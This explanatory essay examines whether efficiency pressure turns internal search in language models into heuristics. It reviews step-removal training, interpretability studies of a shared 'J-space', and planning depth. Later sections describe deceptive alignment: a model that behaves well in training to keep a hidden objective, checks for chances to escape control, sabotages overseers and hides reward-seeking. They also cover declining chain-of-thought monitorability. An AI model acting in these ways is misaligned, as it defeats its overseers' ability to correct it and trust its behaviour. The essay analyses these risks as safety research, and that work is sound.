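A length penalty doesn't specify which steps to drop. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, instead removed all the steps on a schedule. They first trained a model to multiply by writing out the partial products, which for 12 × 34 are 48 and 360. They then deleted these steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left, and continued training until the model could answer 408 without writing any steps.

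An earlier method, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a second network to predict the activations that a model has while it writes out its reasoning. The paper compares the result to people who understand a concept well enough to go directly to the conclusion. With GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 117 million weights, this method solved only 10% of problems with two five-digit numbers, while gradual removal solved 95%.

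Gradual removal also worked on much larger numbers. Writing out the multiplication of two nine-digit numbers takes about 246 tokens. After training, GPT-2 Small got 99% of these problems right without writing any steps, and ran about 11 times as fast. The same model scored 0% when trained on questions and answers alone. Memorisation can't explain the 99%, because the model saw only about 808,000 of roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ possible pairs in training. However, Deng and colleagues tested each model only on held-out problems of the size it had trained on, so these results don't show whether it had learned a method for numbers of any length.

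Gradient descent found the fast method only with a lot of help. Training failed when the researchers removed 16 tokens of written reasoning per pass through the data instead of 8, and in one pair of runs that differed only in their random starting point, only one succeeded. With eleven-digit numbers, the model still needed some of its written steps. Keeping those, it got over 70% of problems right at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

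Results on word problems were weaker. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of GSM8K with written steps and 51% after their removal, compared with 38% when it had trained without them. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion weights, fell from 74% to 31%, compared with 28% when it had trained without written steps, so it kept almost none of the benefit. The results were weaker even though a typical GSM8K solution in these data has only 24 tokens of reasoning, a tenth as many as a typical multiplication solution. One likely reason is that word problems vary more. Every multiplication of a given size uses the same sequence of operations, but a word problem first has to be turned into the right calculation. This fits the argument that heuristics are easiest to learn for a narrow task.

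### What a multiplying network kept

The network might have replaced multiplication with approximate shortcuts, or it might still carry out the steps internally. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* by examining the internal computations of a small transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers using Deng and colleagues' method.

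Multiplication is hard for such a network because a digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of input digits. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. To find digit k of the answer, the network needs the running sum

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The last digit of the running sum ĉₖ is the answer's digit at position k, and the remaining digits are the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 plus the carried 1 = 4, which give the digits 8, 0 and 4 from right to left. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products.

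In the trained network, each head in the first layer attended to a pair of digits, and the network stored information about their product at that position. To write each digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieved the products needed for it. Probes could read the running sum much more accurately from this network than from one trained without written steps. When the researchers changed an input digit, the effects on the answer followed the pattern that multiplication requires.

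The network therefore still uses the partial products from the written method in some form, but instead of working through them in a long written sequence, it gathers them at different positions and combines them later. This counts against the idea that crude shortcuts replaced the method. The network now carries out the method internally and more efficiently. It answered all 1,000 held-out test problems correctly after training on 80,800 examples, about one in a thousand of the possible pairs. Bai and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as partial, and they didn't test the network on longer numbers. The experiment also can't show that a search would survive the same training, because long multiplication is a fixed procedure that never compares alternatives.

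It does show a difficulty for premise 3. When trained only on questions and answers, the same network got less than 1% of problems right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer but never the middle ones. A 12-layer network did no better. Two layers were enough for a fast method, but gradient descent didn't find it from the answers alone.

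Bai and colleagues also trained a network without any written steps, adding a second training objective that rewarded it for predicting the running sum. It reached 99% accuracy, and its attention followed a similar pattern. The slow method gave training useful guidance, as the compiler analogy suggests, but more direct guidance could replace it. By contrast, the two-layer network that lost in-context learning didn't need its earlier strategy to develop the later one.

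The reason for the failure is still disputed. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning connections between distant digits. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distance comes from writing the digits in a line. If the digit products are laid out on a grid, each step needs only neighbouring values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Model size and the amount of training data also matter. Deng and colleagues got 29% on four-digit problems from GPT-2 Small without written steps, using ten times as many training examples. The existence of a fast method therefore doesn't guarantee that training can find it easily.

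### Distilling deliberate methods into direct answers

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat, a large model from Meta, answer questions using several slow methods that involve writing intermediate text. They kept the answers that stayed the same across repeated attempts or after irrelevant changes to the question, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to produce those answers directly. They use the word "compile" for this method and compare it to the way a driver no longer has to think about a familiar route.

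| Task | Original direct answers | Slow method | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of given words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through described flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Answer questions that contain a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Solve GSM8K word problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the letter and coin tasks, the slow method was to rephrase the question before answering. Rephrasing clarifies the question, so the model may no longer have needed it once training had made the task familiar. In a control experiment that supports this, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the letter task, filtered in the same way, and its accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require rephrasing.

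Judging answers comes closer to evaluating candidates. In the slow method, the model listed criteria for comparing two answers, scored both on each criterion, and combined the scores. This took about 2,118 tokens per comparison, while the distilled model used 4. On held-out data similar to its training data, the distilled model's agreement with human judges was 58.4%, compared with 49.1% for the slow method. On MT-bench, a set of questions from eight domains used as the out-of-distribution test, agreement was 72.4%, compared with 64.5% for the slow method. The distilled model probably outperformed its teacher in part because its training data excluded comparisons in which the teacher's verdict changed when the answers swapped places.

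The model can still judge answers to new questions without writing out an evaluation, but it is unclear how. It may still weigh several criteria within a forward pass, or it may have learned to form a quick overall impression of quality. The results also don't show whether it could still list and apply criteria when asked. Knowing this would help to distinguish bypass from replacement. MT-bench tests new subject matter, but the task is still to choose the better of two answers.

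On GSM8K, distillation with 7,461 questions brought no improvement over the original direct score in the table, which comes from a model given eight example answers without reasoning in its prompt. Only about 57% of the answers used for training were correct. Deng and colleagues had much more success on the same kind of problem by removing steps gradually, with 378,000 training examples and different models. It isn't clear which of these differences mattered most, but a single round of training on final answers was not enough to transfer the reasoning.

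### Learning to skip steps

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, tried to train language models to skip intermediate steps, as people do when they become skilled. They point out that a language model has no motive to save effort, so they selected training data to create pressure toward shorter solutions. Their models first learned to solve problems in a stated number of steps. The researchers then asked for one or two fewer steps, kept only the short solutions that were still correct, and mixed these with the full solutions to train the next model. They repeated this five times.

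The three tasks were rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers, and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns. The equation task follows a study of step-skipping in people by Stephen Blessing and John Anderson, the psychologist who proposed knowledge compilation. For each task, the researchers also tested the models on longer problems than any in training. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, before and after the five rounds.

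| Task | Average steps, familiar problems | Accuracy, longer problems | Accuracy, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 3.19 → 2.43 | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Turns | 7.01 → 6.45 | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

Accuracy on familiar problems stayed above 99%. The models that had learned to skip steps did better on most of the longer problems. One would expect them to do worse if they had learned brittle shortcuts. Training for longer on the full solutions alone didn't bring the same gains. A second model, phi-3-mini, also improved on the hardest problems in all three tasks.

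This is best described as streamlining, although the model also did some of the work without writing it down. In the full solutions to the addition problems, each step adds one pair of digits. After several rounds of training, the model often added several digits in a single step, and did so more accurately. The number of written steps fell partly because each step contained more calculation. The model still got only 14% of the longer additions right, so it was far from having a general method.

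The training data also protected the longer method, because every round included the full solutions. Liu and colleagues' models had examples of both ways to solve each problem and never lost reward for taking the longer one. This matters when comparing their results with those from the plain penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, which weakened performance on unfamiliar problems.

### Shorter text need not mean less reasoning

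All these experiments measure savings in written tokens or steps, which can be misleading, as the multiplication results show. Someone who read only the outputs of Bai and colleagues' network could have wrongly concluded that it had stopped calculating and learned to recognise the answers.

The remaining text may also reveal less about what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect its behaviour and intentions from sources such as its chain of thought. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decrease appears at most output lengths, which suggests that shorter answers alone don't explain it. OpenAI's overview doesn't attribute the decrease to length penalties.

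Changes in architecture could widen the gap between written and actual reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which produces no text between loops. The safety experts it quoted feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily claiming that the technique made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

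## General reasoning machinery that remains in large language models

Premise 4 of the efficiency argument, that an optimizer's machinery fades once heuristics handle its tasks, is least likely to hold for large language models, because their training text is so varied. The machinery seems more likely to remain and be bypassed on routine tasks. If so, disabling it should harm performance on unfamiliar tasks and barely affect routine ones.

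Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic ran an experiment close to this one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they identified a small set of internal representations that Anthropic's Claude models use for unwritten reasoning, and then suppressed them. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes work mostly in isolation but share a small amount of information through a common store.

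### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know which words the activations in a middle layer make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activations at that layer, and h_final is those at the end of the network for the same token or a later one. J_ℓ is a grid of numbers that estimates how a small change in the middle of the network affects the end. Averaging over 1,000 text samples separates a general disposition to mention spiders, for example, from the role of spiders in any one text. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a grid of derivatives.

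Each token therefore has its own direction in a layer's activations. In the middle layers, only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The J-space is the set of activation patterns that can be made by adding together a few of these directions. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal also took effect earlier in the network than swapping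 the answer, so the spider direction probably doesn't just encode the answer 8.

Because the lens is built to find words, it will find them whether or not the model reasons with them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each unwritten step without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials. That fell to 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

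### Routine work that bypasses the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks that depended on the same piece of information. In one case, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the Spanish direction for the French one.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
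| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage, which contains a French sentence, changes language | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. To write Spanish, the model must have information about the language that the swap didn't change. It needs the J-space only to report the language or to use it for something unusual.

The same division is clearer with line length. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with short lines, it breaks each line at about the right place, but no numbers appear in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the corresponding sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The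 model can evidently keep a count in a specialised form and convert it to a more flexible one when a task needs it.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a range of layers, and measured performance on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest removal barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge sentiment or grammar, find the odd one out, or pick answers out of a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to almost zero. The model also became worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, decoding simple ciphers, summarising, translating, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. On ordinary text, most of its next-word predictions changed little.

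This is what bypass predicts, although it's not entirely clear which tasks count as "routine". Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but performance on trivia questions fell sharply. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, which would make the claim that automatic work bypasses the J-space true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

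The results are evidence that heuristics have not fully replaced the general machinery in these models, but they don't test premise 4 under the conditions it assumes. The J-space still improves some predictions on ordinary text, such as those that depend on working out the topic of a clinical paper from its context, so training still favors keeping it. A fair test would need a model in which the general machinery had stopped being useful during training.

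The study also examined a model before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. The J-space existed before this stage and remained in use afterwards, but its content changed. After post-training, words for the assistant's likely reaction appeared in it while the model was still reading the user's message. For example, "unsafe" appeared when a user reported a large overdose of a painkiller. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space first formed, or whether it grew or shrank as the model became better at routine prediction.

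### Parts that serve many tasks

Machinery is general only if different tasks use it. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and made the same swap in each, replacing the direction for France with the one for China. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

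The researchers also found attention heads that specialise in passing J-space content from one token to another. When they switched off the top 1% of these heads in the middle layers, the model's success at reporting a concept they had planted in its activations fell from 54% to 9% of trials. Switching off random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the specialised heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so most routine prediction can do without this shared machinery.

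Training may produce a shared format because it can take less space to store than separate connections. Suppose that 50 circuits in a network can each identify a concept and 50 others can each use any of those concepts. Connecting every pair directly takes 2,500 links. If all the circuits use a common format, 100 links are enough, one for each circuit. The facts themselves still need space, since no general rule gives the capital of France. Wentworth expects the same kind of saving from a search that works for many goals, and the saving grows with the variety of tasks. It doesn't require a search, however. A system that looks up an animal and then looks up its number of legs is reusing parts without comparing any options.

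### Where narrow heuristics do the work

Some abilities that look general may be collections of special cases. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) describes a neuron, in layer 30 of a language model, that raises the scores of the tokens "5", "05" and "005". The paper classifies this neuron under two heuristics, one for results between 4 and 6 and another for results with the digit pattern 005.

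Many such neurons could together produce a correct sum even though none of them adds. To take an invented example, for 226 + 68, one group might boost results in the 290s and another might boost results that end in 4. Only 294 would get a boost from both. A model that worked this way could be good at arithmetic over a familiar range without having learned a procedure for adding numbers of any length.

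The J-space results on arithmetic are mixed. Number words had the weakest presence of the four categories in the swap experiment, and swapping them mostly failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not capture how it represents them. But when Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, and interventions confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation. The two findings are compatible, since a model could obtain each intermediate result from a bag of heuristics and pass it on through a more general mechanism.

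*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a limit to this chaining in questions that require two facts in a row, such as who the mother of a certain singer is. Language models generalise reliably to new combinations when the second step stays within the training distribution, but fail when it doesn't, even though they know both facts separately. A fully general mechanism would combine any two facts it could retrieve. The paper proposes looped architectures as a remedy, because they align the representations in different layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models work through such questions one step per stage of the network, as the spider example suggests.

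This evidence rules out a single general reasoner that does all the difficult reasoning. It doesn't show that heuristics replaced a general method, because none of these studies found that the models had once used a more general method to add numbers or combine facts and later stopped. Gradient descent may have found the heuristics first.

### Planning a rhyme

Planning helps a language model write rhyming verse, since the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a couplet. They found that features for candidate rhyme words were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the planned word at the line break and inserted another, the line ended differently. The same intervention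 at other positions had no effect.

The Jacobian lens shows that a planned rhyme also affects the words leading up to it. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was visible in its J-space at the start of the line. When the researchers swapped in "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead, so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

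*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines a model as planning only if one internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before that word. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

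It is unclear how common such planning is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched activations to test whether the models used this information, only Gemma-3-27B did. *What's the plan?*, however, reports that steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, can change the rhyme in many models. The results may differ because steering inserts an artificial signal, which could affect a model even if the weaker signal it produces on its own has little influence.

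This kind of planning therefore remains in some large models, to varying extents. A plan for the end of a line is also very short compared with the plans safety researchers have in mind.

### How many steps fit into one pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far ahead language models can plan without writing down intermediate steps. The task uses a star-shaped map with several branches of equal length. The input lists the connections between points and names the end of one branch, and the model must answer with the first point on the path from the centre to that end. All the branches look alike from the centre, so no simple rule about the nearby points helps. Longer branches require the model to trace more steps internally.

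| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch on this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Further training on this task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues trained each model on one depth at a time and rewarded only the final answer. Models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet models that had learned a strategy on shallower maps could apply it at depths up to eight. The networks can therefore carry out the deeper strategy, and the difficulty is in learning it. A partly learned strategy gets no reward on this task, so gradient descent has little to guide it. Xu and colleagues note that earlier researchers got small transformers to plan at least 15 steps ahead by mixing easy and hard maps in training.

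Training can fail to find a fast internal method even when one exists, as with multiplication. This weakens premise 3 and limits how much unwritten planning to expect in large models. Broad training data presumably contain easy versions of many problems, which should help training find such methods, but even GPT-5.4 reached only seven steps.

On maps with three or more branches that the small transformer could solve, its attention was concentrated on the path from the named end back to the centre, which suggests that it traced that one path in reverse. On maps it couldn't solve, its attention was spread almost evenly over all the branches. Tracing one path backwards produces a correct plan without evaluating any alternatives, so it could meet Wentworth's definition of search, but not Vendrov's.

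Models show a similar mix of ability and limitation in other reasoning they don't write out. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on small systems of equations. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model has to find that da is 81 before it can work out that 3da − 79 is 164. When answering immediately, DeepSeek V3 got 31% of such problems right and Kimi K2 got 18%. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values from earlier steps of the calculation formed in earlier layers.

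Brauer and colleagues also checked Anthropic's method outside the Claude models, although one of them works at Anthropic. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two facts and add them, a Jacobian lens fitted to the model located both facts and their sum in the same places as the logit lens, an older and simpler tool.

### General machinery, search and a persistent objective

According to the efficiency argument, internal optimizers should disappear from large language models. The conclusion from the J-space that these models still contain them combines three separate claims.

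Good evidence supports the existence of general machinery, at least in the Claude models. One representation feeds many operations, a small set of attention heads carries it between tokens, and interventions on it change the answers. The evidence is weaker for other models, and the failures on two-fact questions show that the machinery is general only to a degree.

Whether this machinery performs a search is much less certain. The rhyme experiments come closest to showing one, because features for candidate rhyme words were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it chose a word. To show a search in the narrow sense, researchers would also have to find scores for these candidates that affect the choice. Several associations could instead add up to favour one rhyme. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch, and the prompt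 named both strategies. Only the appropriate strategy was strongly present in the J-space. If the model compared the two, it did so outside the J-space or before the lens could show it.

The J-space is also an incomplete record of what happens inside the model. The lens finds only concepts with single-token names, and it lists them without showing how they relate to one another. For example, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which process connects them. The lens could completely miss a search over plans that lack single-token names, so not finding a search is weak evidence that none exists.

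One experiment bears on the remaining claim, that the machinery serves a persistent objective of its own. Other researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers in training, and to hide this aim. It did so by exploiting their supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the strongest 25 words in this model's J-space at the start of its answers, even when the question was what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

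So a model can carry a representation of an objective across unrelated tasks. But the researchers had put this objective into the model, and the presence of two words doesn't show that the model uses them to choose among plans. The study contains no comparable example of an objective that arose without anyone training for it. In the base model, before post-training, the J-space didn't appear to favour any particular point of view. Much of its content depended on the immediate task, such as the animal in a question or the rhyme for a line. General machinery can serve whatever goal the current text sets without containing a lasting goal.

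### Optimization by the whole system

All the experiments on planning depth prevent the model, by design, from writing out its steps. When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the path, the models solved maps that required 20 steps, the most tested. Learning this took only 20 training updates. With written steps, the number of layers no longer limits the length of the calculation.

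Writing out reasoning also partly substitutes for the J-space. When the J-space was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its ability to solve grade-school mathematics problems if it wrote out its reasoning than if it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model storing in the text what it would otherwise have to hold internally. Each pass adds only one token to the text, but the text can hold far more than the roughly 25 concepts active in the J-space at once.

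A system made of many passes can therefore search even if no single pass does. Suppose a language model has to plan a delivery route. It writes down one route with an estimated time of 50 minutes, then a second estimated at 40. It records that a bridge on the second route is closed and writes a third, estimated at 43. It then compares the three and picks the third. Learned heuristics could propose each route, estimate its time and choose the smaller of two numbers, while the text holds the candidates, their scores and the instruction to find a quick route. Together, the passes and the text form a search by Vendrov's definition, with an explicit objective, although a researcher who examined any one pass might find only rules that map an input to an answer.

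Compiling every search inside the forward pass into heuristics would leave this outer loop of written search in place. Better heuristics would make the loop more effective, because the model would propose better routes and judge them more accurately. Penalties on written length discourage the loop, but a model that has to solve new problems can still get more reward by writing out a search than by guessing. If the loop's objective comes from the user's instruction, it lasts only as long as that text stays in use, and the next conversation can replace it. For the system to be a persistent internal optimizer in the stricter sense, its weights would have to produce the same objective each time, whatever the instruction was.

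## Whether fewer internal optimizers would mean safer systems

Fewer internal optimizers would not guarantee a safer system. If efficiency pressure turns search into heuristics, the finished network has no objective of its own that could conflict with the one its programmers chose, but heuristics can cause harm without any search. Training may also leave some optimizers in place, and a penalty on computation could affect which objectives they pursue.

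### Deceptive alignment and the extra work it takes

Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can modify the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three.

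An optimizer must meet three conditions to behave like this. Its objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must represent roughly what training rewards, and it must predict that the threat of modification will end. A maze solver whose objective concerns only the current maze fails the first condition, so pretending would not advance its objective.

A deceptively aligned model has to solve the training task and also work out why it should. Two posts from 2022 argue that penalizing computation would therefore count against it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three programs:

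| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A close approximation to the training objective | How to achieve it |
| Slow deceptive | The simplest possible objective | That it must pass training, what training rewards, and how to achieve that |
| Fast deceptive | Both objectives and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the matching objective |

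The test could be whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a number far too large for known computers to factor. The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so a preference for either short or fast programs would favor the honest one. The slow deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but takes more time, so the result depends on how training weighs length against time. One guess in the post is that storing a useful fact is usually more efficient than finding it again by search, because a search also has to consider wrong answers. The post describes this intuition as vague and suggests measuring the trade-off in current models.

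In the other post, *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Paul Colognese argues that the type of penalty matters. Suppose a model may write up to 1,000 tokens and an easy task needs only 300. A cap leaves 700 tokens for deceptive planning, while a penalty on average computation discourages the model from using them.

Colognese defines misbehaviour to exclude anything that contributes to good performance. But if a model already has a different objective, deciding to cooperate improves its performance, because it might not do the task otherwise. The reasoning behind that decision is wasteful only compared with an honest model that does the same task without it. The penalty helps if training can find that honest model, which Colognese acknowledges is not guaranteed.

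### How much an honest model would save

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the extra reasoning a deceptive model must do with the extra weights an honest model may need to represent a more complicated goal. He imagines a network with a trillion weights that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If deciding to do well in training for the sake of a later goal takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available steps. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the weights, or 0.0001%. He therefore guesses that the deceptive model's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

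The comparison depends heavily on how much training penalizes a step relative to a weight. Ten steps are a larger percentage of total steps than a million weights are of total weights, but penalizing equal percentages equally means that one step counts as much as 100 million weights. Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if a step counts for more than 100,000 weights. Under the speed prior that adds the logarithm of running time to program length, a 0.1% increase in time adds about 0.0014 bits, so an honest objective that took even one more bit to describe would lose.

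In an ordinary forward pass, the extra reasoning matters only if it uses layers that could have improved the answer. Carlsmith notes that a network might do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task, and he thinks other influences, such as when developers stop training, could outweigh differences this small. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect that, on a complex task, looking for opportunities to defect may take little computation compared with the task itself.

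Carlsmith thinks the extra computation is more substantial when a model has to do more than decide to cooperate. It may need to check repeatedly whether it could escape human control, while its overseers set traps that look like real opportunities. If it also sabotages their work, it has to invent explanations and keep them consistent. A speed penalty should therefore work better alongside frequent and varied tests, which Colognese also recommends. A model that behaves well until an obvious opportunity appears avoids most of this extra computation.

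### Stored conclusions and searches inside searches

A deceptive model doesn't have to repeat all its reasoning on every run. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger points out that a model with memory can store what training rewards and look it up later, so the speed penalty applies only to the lookup time. The post on speed and simplicity acknowledges that if memory lasts from one training episode to the next, a model could spread the computation for planning over so many episodes that the penalty has almost no effect. It recommends avoiding this kind of memory.

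Training can also store such a conclusion in the weights. Carlsmith adds that once a stored rule such as "do well in training" produces good behaviour, gradient descent might keep the rule and remove the objective that led to it. This would remove the deception itself, which favours the efficiency argument. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the hidden objective instead "crystallizes". Since it barely affects the model's outputs in training, little would change it except random drift and any penalties on time or description length.

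An objective that has no effect during training might fade or survive, as an unused maze search might, and nobody has measured which is more likely. If the model keeps checking for opportunities to pursue the objective, then the objective is still in use and the checks take computation.

A model may also run its own search for an algorithm, and the speed penalty on the model does not necessarily apply to the algorithms it finds. A programmer with ten minutes to write a sorting program will probably choose the method that is easiest to write, even if it runs slowly. Hubinger expects a fast search over algorithms to favor simple ones in a similar way. These simple algorithms may be deceptive, and he bases his argument about minimal circuits on this possibility. He also concedes that a preference for simplicity has the same problem, since the simplest search does not necessarily look for the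 simplest algorithm.

These objections weaken the hope, but Hubinger still thinks that a stronger preference for speed would probably increase safety overall, even if it might make models less capable. The argument also concerns which of several finished models training prefers. The post on speed and simplicity leaves open the possibility that a model acquires a poor objective early in training, before it knows that it is in training, and later tries to protect that objective.

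### When a time penalty favours the wrong objective

Even without deception, a penalty on running time can make an optimizer's objective worse. Hubinger and colleagues call such a penalty a "double-edged sword" because it may make optimizers less likely to form, but it favors those that pursue a proxy, an easier goal that usually leads to the intended one. The proxy's usefulness is already established during training, so the optimizer can spend its own computation on planning.

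Suppose one optimizer models the intended goal fully, scores 0.95 in training and takes 1,000 steps, while another pursues a proxy, scores 0.93 and takes 600 steps. Without a time penalty, the first scores higher. With a penalty of 0.0001 per step, the first ends up with 0.85 and the second with 0.87. The second scores higher whenever the penalty exceeds 0.00005 per step, although it does worse on the task itself.

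The proxy may then fail in new conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. In a house with potted plants, it may vacuum up the soil. Better planning would only make the robot better at finding soil.

Their main example is again human evolution, which made people care directly about food and comfort instead of about spreading their genes. Early humans may not have had the computing power to work out how each action affected their chances of reproducing, and anyone who did work it out would have had less left for planning a hunt. Caring about food and comfort is a shortcut that works less well when circumstances change. For instance, people can now decide not to have children while still pursuing food and comfort very effectively.

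Evolution was under other pressures besides time. Early humans couldn't observe DNA, so to care about their genes directly they would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which the genome would have had to describe. Food and pain are much easier to specify because people sense them directly. A preference for short descriptions would therefore favour the same proxies as time pressure. The human case shows that selection can produce optimizers with proxy goals, but not how much time pressure contributed.

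The strength of the pressure depends on two features of the training tasks. First, a proxy is useful only if its link to the intended goal stays fairly stable across training. Second, complicated environments offer more proxies to choose from, and storing the link saves more computation because working it out at run time takes more. Varied tasks may therefore preserve search, as the diversity argument predicts, while making it more likely that the search has a slightly wrong objective.

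A time penalty could thus reduce deceptive alignment but increase ordinary proxy-seeking. That may be a good trade. The vacuuming robot isn't trying to pass the test, so testers can catch the problem by putting it in a room with a potted plant, provided they think to include one.

### Heuristics with bad goals

Replacing an optimizer with heuristics doesn't remove this problem. Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated lunar lander that trains only on landing pads painted red. It might learn to fire the right thruster slightly harder when there is red ground to the left, and to fire both equally when the red ground is directly below. Following these rules doesn't involve comparing options. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will guide itself competently into the crater.

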